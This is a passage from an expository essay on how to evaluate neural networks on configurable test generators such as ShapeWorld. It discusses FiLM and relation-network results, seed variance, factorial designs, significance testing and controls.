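The unified settings made FiLM worse and the other two much better. With pretrained features, FiLM's lead over the relation network shrank from about 40 points to at most five, so most of that lead had come from the settings. Kuhnle suspects the other two gained from batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training. He had to write his own version of the relation network and never matched its published score.

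FiLM's results on ShapeWorld changed even more. The table compares its validation accuracy (in per cent) in the 2018 study by Kuhnle and colleagues with the unified version's accuracy in the thesis.

| Statements | Example | 2018 study | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | "There is a cyan square or a circle is green." | 99.9 | about 74 |
| Numbers | "At least two shapes are green." | 99.6 | about 90 |
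| Implicit-relational | "The left circle is blue." | 52.9 | about 97 |
| Superlatives | "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle." | 50.8 | about 97 |

The 2018 results alone would suggest that FiLM handles "or" perfectly and can't learn "the left circle", while the thesis alone would suggest almost the opposite.

The 2018 version had six convolutional layers for the image instead of three, and its language network was eight times as wide. Shapes could overlap in the thesis data, and its implicit-relational statements and superlatives compared only position, while the 2018 ones also compared size and shade. Overlap explains little of the drop on logical statements, because removing it in the thesis raised accuracy by at most four points. Kuhnle thinks that both the hyperparameters and changes to ShapeWorld contributed. To separate their effects, he would have needed to train both versions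 of FiLM on both versions of the data, and he has only two of those four combinations. He advises readers to compare his scores only with others from the same setup.

### Adding and removing one part

A researcher can learn more about an architecture by changing one part at a time. Under the unified settings, FiLM and the relation network did best on spatial statements. They scored about 77% and 74% on explicit ones, such as "A square is to the left of a circle", and both reached about 97% on implicit ones. They were also the only networks with coordinate maps, which record the position of each cell in the image.

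In *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2019) therefore removed the maps from these two networks and added them to three others, with three training runs for each version. One of the others, called the multimodal core, resembles the relation network but processes single image locations instead of pairs. The relation network did no better than the multimodal core, whether both had maps or neither did. Processing locations in pairs, the relation network's main idea, made no difference on these statements.

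FiLM did equally well without the maps, so it had another way to handle positions. Its convolutional layers process neighbouring cells together, and four of them are enough to cover the whole image. When Kuhnle and Copestake added convolutional layers to the multimodal core, accuracy did not improve. When they also made the core combine image and statement using FiLM's scales and shifts, its accuracy came close to FiLM's. A researcher who had tested only the convolutional layers would have concluded that they don't help.

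### Equal scores, different networks

A different random seed produces a different network even if all other settings stay the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. These networks may behave differently on other data. This problem is separate from that of a shortcut that improves the score on ordinary test data, because every training run should learn such a shortcut and fail in the same way.

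D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by training the same network repeatedly with different seeds and checking that the ordinary scores are nearly equal. They then run stress tests on inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. They look for differences between runs that are larger than chance would produce and that the ordinary scores don't predict.

Across 50 training runs of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds, average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. On artificially brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so testing brightness alone would have hidden how much the seed can affect accuracy.

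The differences can be much larger for language. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where chance was 50%.

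Repeated runs are less important for ordinary test scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage had been luck with particular test images. Jordan notes exceptions when training is unstable and when the test data differ from the training data. Both conditions are common in multi-configuration analysis.

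### How many training runs?

An average over runs can also be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of seeds. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, and the average described neither group. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with network size, but a researcher with one run per size could have seen either steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The large standard deviations on CLOSURE may reflect a similar split.

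It is therefore better to report how many runs succeeded. If a share *p* of all possible runs would succeed, the probability that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that *n* failures leave plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If every run fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 5% after 59. Three failed runs are therefore compatible with a network that usually learns the task. Even 59 failures don't show whether the network would learn it with other learning rates or training data.

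### Five factors for "left of"

The table gives a possible design for a study of when FiLM learns "left of". A factor is something the researcher varies, and its levels are the values it takes.

| Factor | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects per picture | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Largest overlap between shapes | none | 10% | 25% |
| Objects described by | colour | shape | both |
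| Easier statements in the training data | none | 25% | 50% |
| Convolutional layers for the image | 3 | 4 | 6 |

There is reason to suspect each of these. The first, second and fourth seemed to affect FiLM in the 2018 study, and the fifth is one of the differences between Kuhnle's two versions. As for the third, Kuhnle and Copestake found that FiLM was right on 95% of statements like "A red shape is above a blue shape" but only about 66% of those like "A square is above a circle".

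A full factorial design includes every combination, or cell. Here that means 3⁵ = 243 cells, or 729 runs if each cell is trained three times. Most of Kuhnle's runs of 100,000 iterations took two to three hours on one graphics processor, so the design would take roughly 1,500 to 2,200 hours, or two to three months. Runs of 200,000 iterations, which he often used, would double that. Generating the data would add even more time, because Kuhnle reports that it takes much longer than training.

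Testing a finished model takes much less work. Someone testing a vision-language model can't change the last two factors, and the other three give only 27 cells, none of which requires training or training data. This made it practical for *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) to build a test set, FactorAtlas, that combines 8 shapes, 12 colours, 10 surface patterns and 24 variations in viewpoint, lighting and background. Every colour appears equally often with every shape and pattern in the resulting 23,040 images, so a model can't guess one of these attributes from another.

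### Main effects and interactions

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines a main effect as the average influence of one factor and an interaction as the amount by which the joint influence of several factors differs from the sum of their separate influences.

Removing the overlap between shapes raised FiLM's accuracy by 0.3 points on existential statements and by 44.4 points on number statements. The main effect of overlap, averaged over the two kinds of statement, is about 22 points, which is wrong for both. The important result is the interaction between overlap and statement type, which a researcher could not have found by studying overlap with only one kind of statement.

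The design for "left of" has ten independent comparisons for main effects (two for each factor), 40 for interactions between two factors, and 192 for interactions among three or more. If these last interactions are small, most of the runs add little, and a smaller design may be enough.

### What a smaller design misses

A researcher can save runs by numbering each factor's levels 0, 1 and 2 and keeping only the cells whose five numbers add up to a multiple of three. This leaves 81 cells, or 243 runs, which take about 490 to 730 hours. Every pair of levels from different factors still appears equally often. The researcher can estimate all the main effects and two-factor interactions if interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

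If they are not, some of their effect will appear to come from something else, which statisticians call aliasing. For instance, the level of easier statements and the number of layers together determine the sum of the other three factors' levels, up to a multiple of three. An apparent interaction between easier statements and layers could therefore come from the number of objects, the overlap and the descriptions acting together.

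Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a design of this kind to test five changes to a small language model, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each. Adding only a gate that adjusts the output of the attention layers lowered the model's error measure by 0.019, but the gate made no detectable difference on average across the 16 combinations. Testing the gate alone would therefore have suggested an improvement that mostly disappears when the other changes are present.

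In the combinations Sengupta selected, whether the gate was on depended on the other four changes. Its measured average effect therefore includes any interaction among those four. Only testing new combinations, not adding seeds, can separate the two. The extra seeds showed that results varied much less between runs than he had first estimated from a single seed. With this smaller estimate of the variation, he could also detect the benefit of a fourth change, extra normalisation.

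How small a design can be depends on what it has to estimate. According to *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review, the number of cells in a regular design, which follows a rule like the one above, must be a power of the number of levels. The next size down from 81 is therefore 27, which is too few to estimate the 50 comparisons and the overall average. Irregular designs allow more sizes. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which studies language models that look up documents before they answer, uses a computer search to choose 242 of 30,720 combinations. That is ten more than the minimum needed to estimate the main effects and two-factor interactions, and the extra ten make it possible to measure noise.

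If the aim is only to find failures, even fewer cells may be enough. A covering array includes every pair of levels at least once. In an example from *FairSense* (2025) with ten yes-or-no factors, 12 configurations cover every pair, while covering every combination would take 1,024. Such a design would reveal a network that always fails when pictures are crowded and shapes overlap, but it could miss one that fails only when the statement also describes objects by shape alone.

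### Guessing and false alarms

Suppose each network takes a test of 10,000 true-or-false items, half of them true. If it guesses, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005,

or 0.5 percentage points. FiLM's 50.6% on relational statements in the 2018 study is 1.2 standard errors above chance, and a guessing network would do at least that well about 12% of the time. Its 52.9% on implicit-relational statements is 5.8 standard errors above chance, so guessing is not a plausible explanation.

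FiLM may still have learned nothing about position. On the later version of ShapeWorld, the network that was given only the statements often scored around 60%, and one that was given only the pictures reached 55% on comparative statements. Without the same baselines for the 2018 data, FiLM's score of 52.9% is hardly evidence of any ability.

The formula assumes the items are independent. CLEVR has ten questions for each picture, and a model that misreads a picture may get several of them wrong, so the true uncertainty can be larger than the formula gives.

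The standard error also leaves out differences between training runs. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose the one true statement about a picture from three. With one seed, its error rate on 1,000 test items fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 2,600. The drop between 2,000 and 2,348 examples was statistically significant. They then repeated the training with three new seeds, and the average error was about 4% at every size. The first networks did differ in accuracy, but not because of the extra data.

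Testing many cells can also produce false positives. If a researcher counts any result as significant that guessing would produce less than 5% of the time, and all 243 networks are guessing, about 12 of them (0.05 × 243) will seem to do better than chance. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 10,000 items per cell, this raises the lowest significant score only from about 50.8% to 51.8%, and a researcher with a generator can usually produce that many items for every cell.

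Comparisons between networks need the same kind of correction. Hoque and Hossain compared ten systems in 45 pairs and corrected for all 45 comparisons. The advantage of fine-tuning over their best prompt remained significant, but the difference between their two best fine-tuned models was not significant even before the correction. Significance is also a very low standard for claims about ability. A score of 51.8% would clearly fail Kuhnle's standard of close to 100%.

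### Choosing configurations to suit an argument

These corrections work only if researchers report all their tests. Suppose a network succeeds on 95% of a generator's configurations. A critic who tries 20 at random has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one failure. The critic could then publish only the failures, or the network's developer could publish only the successes.

Kuhnle cites the medical researcher John Ioannidis, who argued that findings are less likely to be true in fields where researchers have more freedom to choose designs, definitions and outcomes. Kuhnle applies this to machine learning in general, but a configurable generator gives its users more of that freedom than a fixed dataset does.

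Researchers can limit the problem by stating their predictions before the test. In their study of "most", for example, Kuhnle and Copestake predicted which layouts should be easier for a network that pairs objects, then built scenes to check. A public list of factors, levels and success criteria would help more, because readers could see which combinations of factors and levels were missing from the results.

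This fits awkwardly with Kuhnle's method, in which each result suggests the next test. The obvious compromise is to explore freely, then confirm any finding on configurations and seeds not used in the exploration. New items from the same configuration would not be enough, since they would only reduce the sampling error. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* similarly used six of twelve visual contexts to choose and adjust its method, then fixed all the details and tested the method on the other six.

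Kuhnle starts by assuming that a network lacks the ability being tested, which guards against giving it too much credit. But a faulty test would seem to confirm that assumption, so researchers also need a control that any working network should pass. Kuhnle used existential statements about pictures of a single shape, which he expected every serious network to learn perfectly. Most did within 30,000 iterations, but the relation network did not do so reliably even in 100,000. It reached 99% with two shapes per picture, so it could evidently recognise shapes, and its failure on the simplest pictures came from unstable training. If Kuhnle had used only the single-shape pictures, he might have concluded that the network lacked a very basic ability.

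A test also needs controls that should fail, such as networks given only the statement or only the picture. Control results can also vary between runs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a control that disabled randomly chosen parts of the language model Pythia 1B. The original seed gave a value of 36%, while eight other seeds averaged 8%. In another model, OLMo 1B, all the seeds gave nearly the same value.

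Testing people on the same configurations as the networks can expose unclear items. Kuhnle's number statements include "Not three squares are red", which the generator counts as true whenever the number of red squares is anything but three. He concedes that some of these sentences may sound unnatural. A network trained on ShapeWorld can learn the generator's meaning, but a vision-language model learned English elsewhere and might reasonably read the sentence differently. If people also disagree with the generator, the model's disagreement with it is poor evidence that the model can't count.
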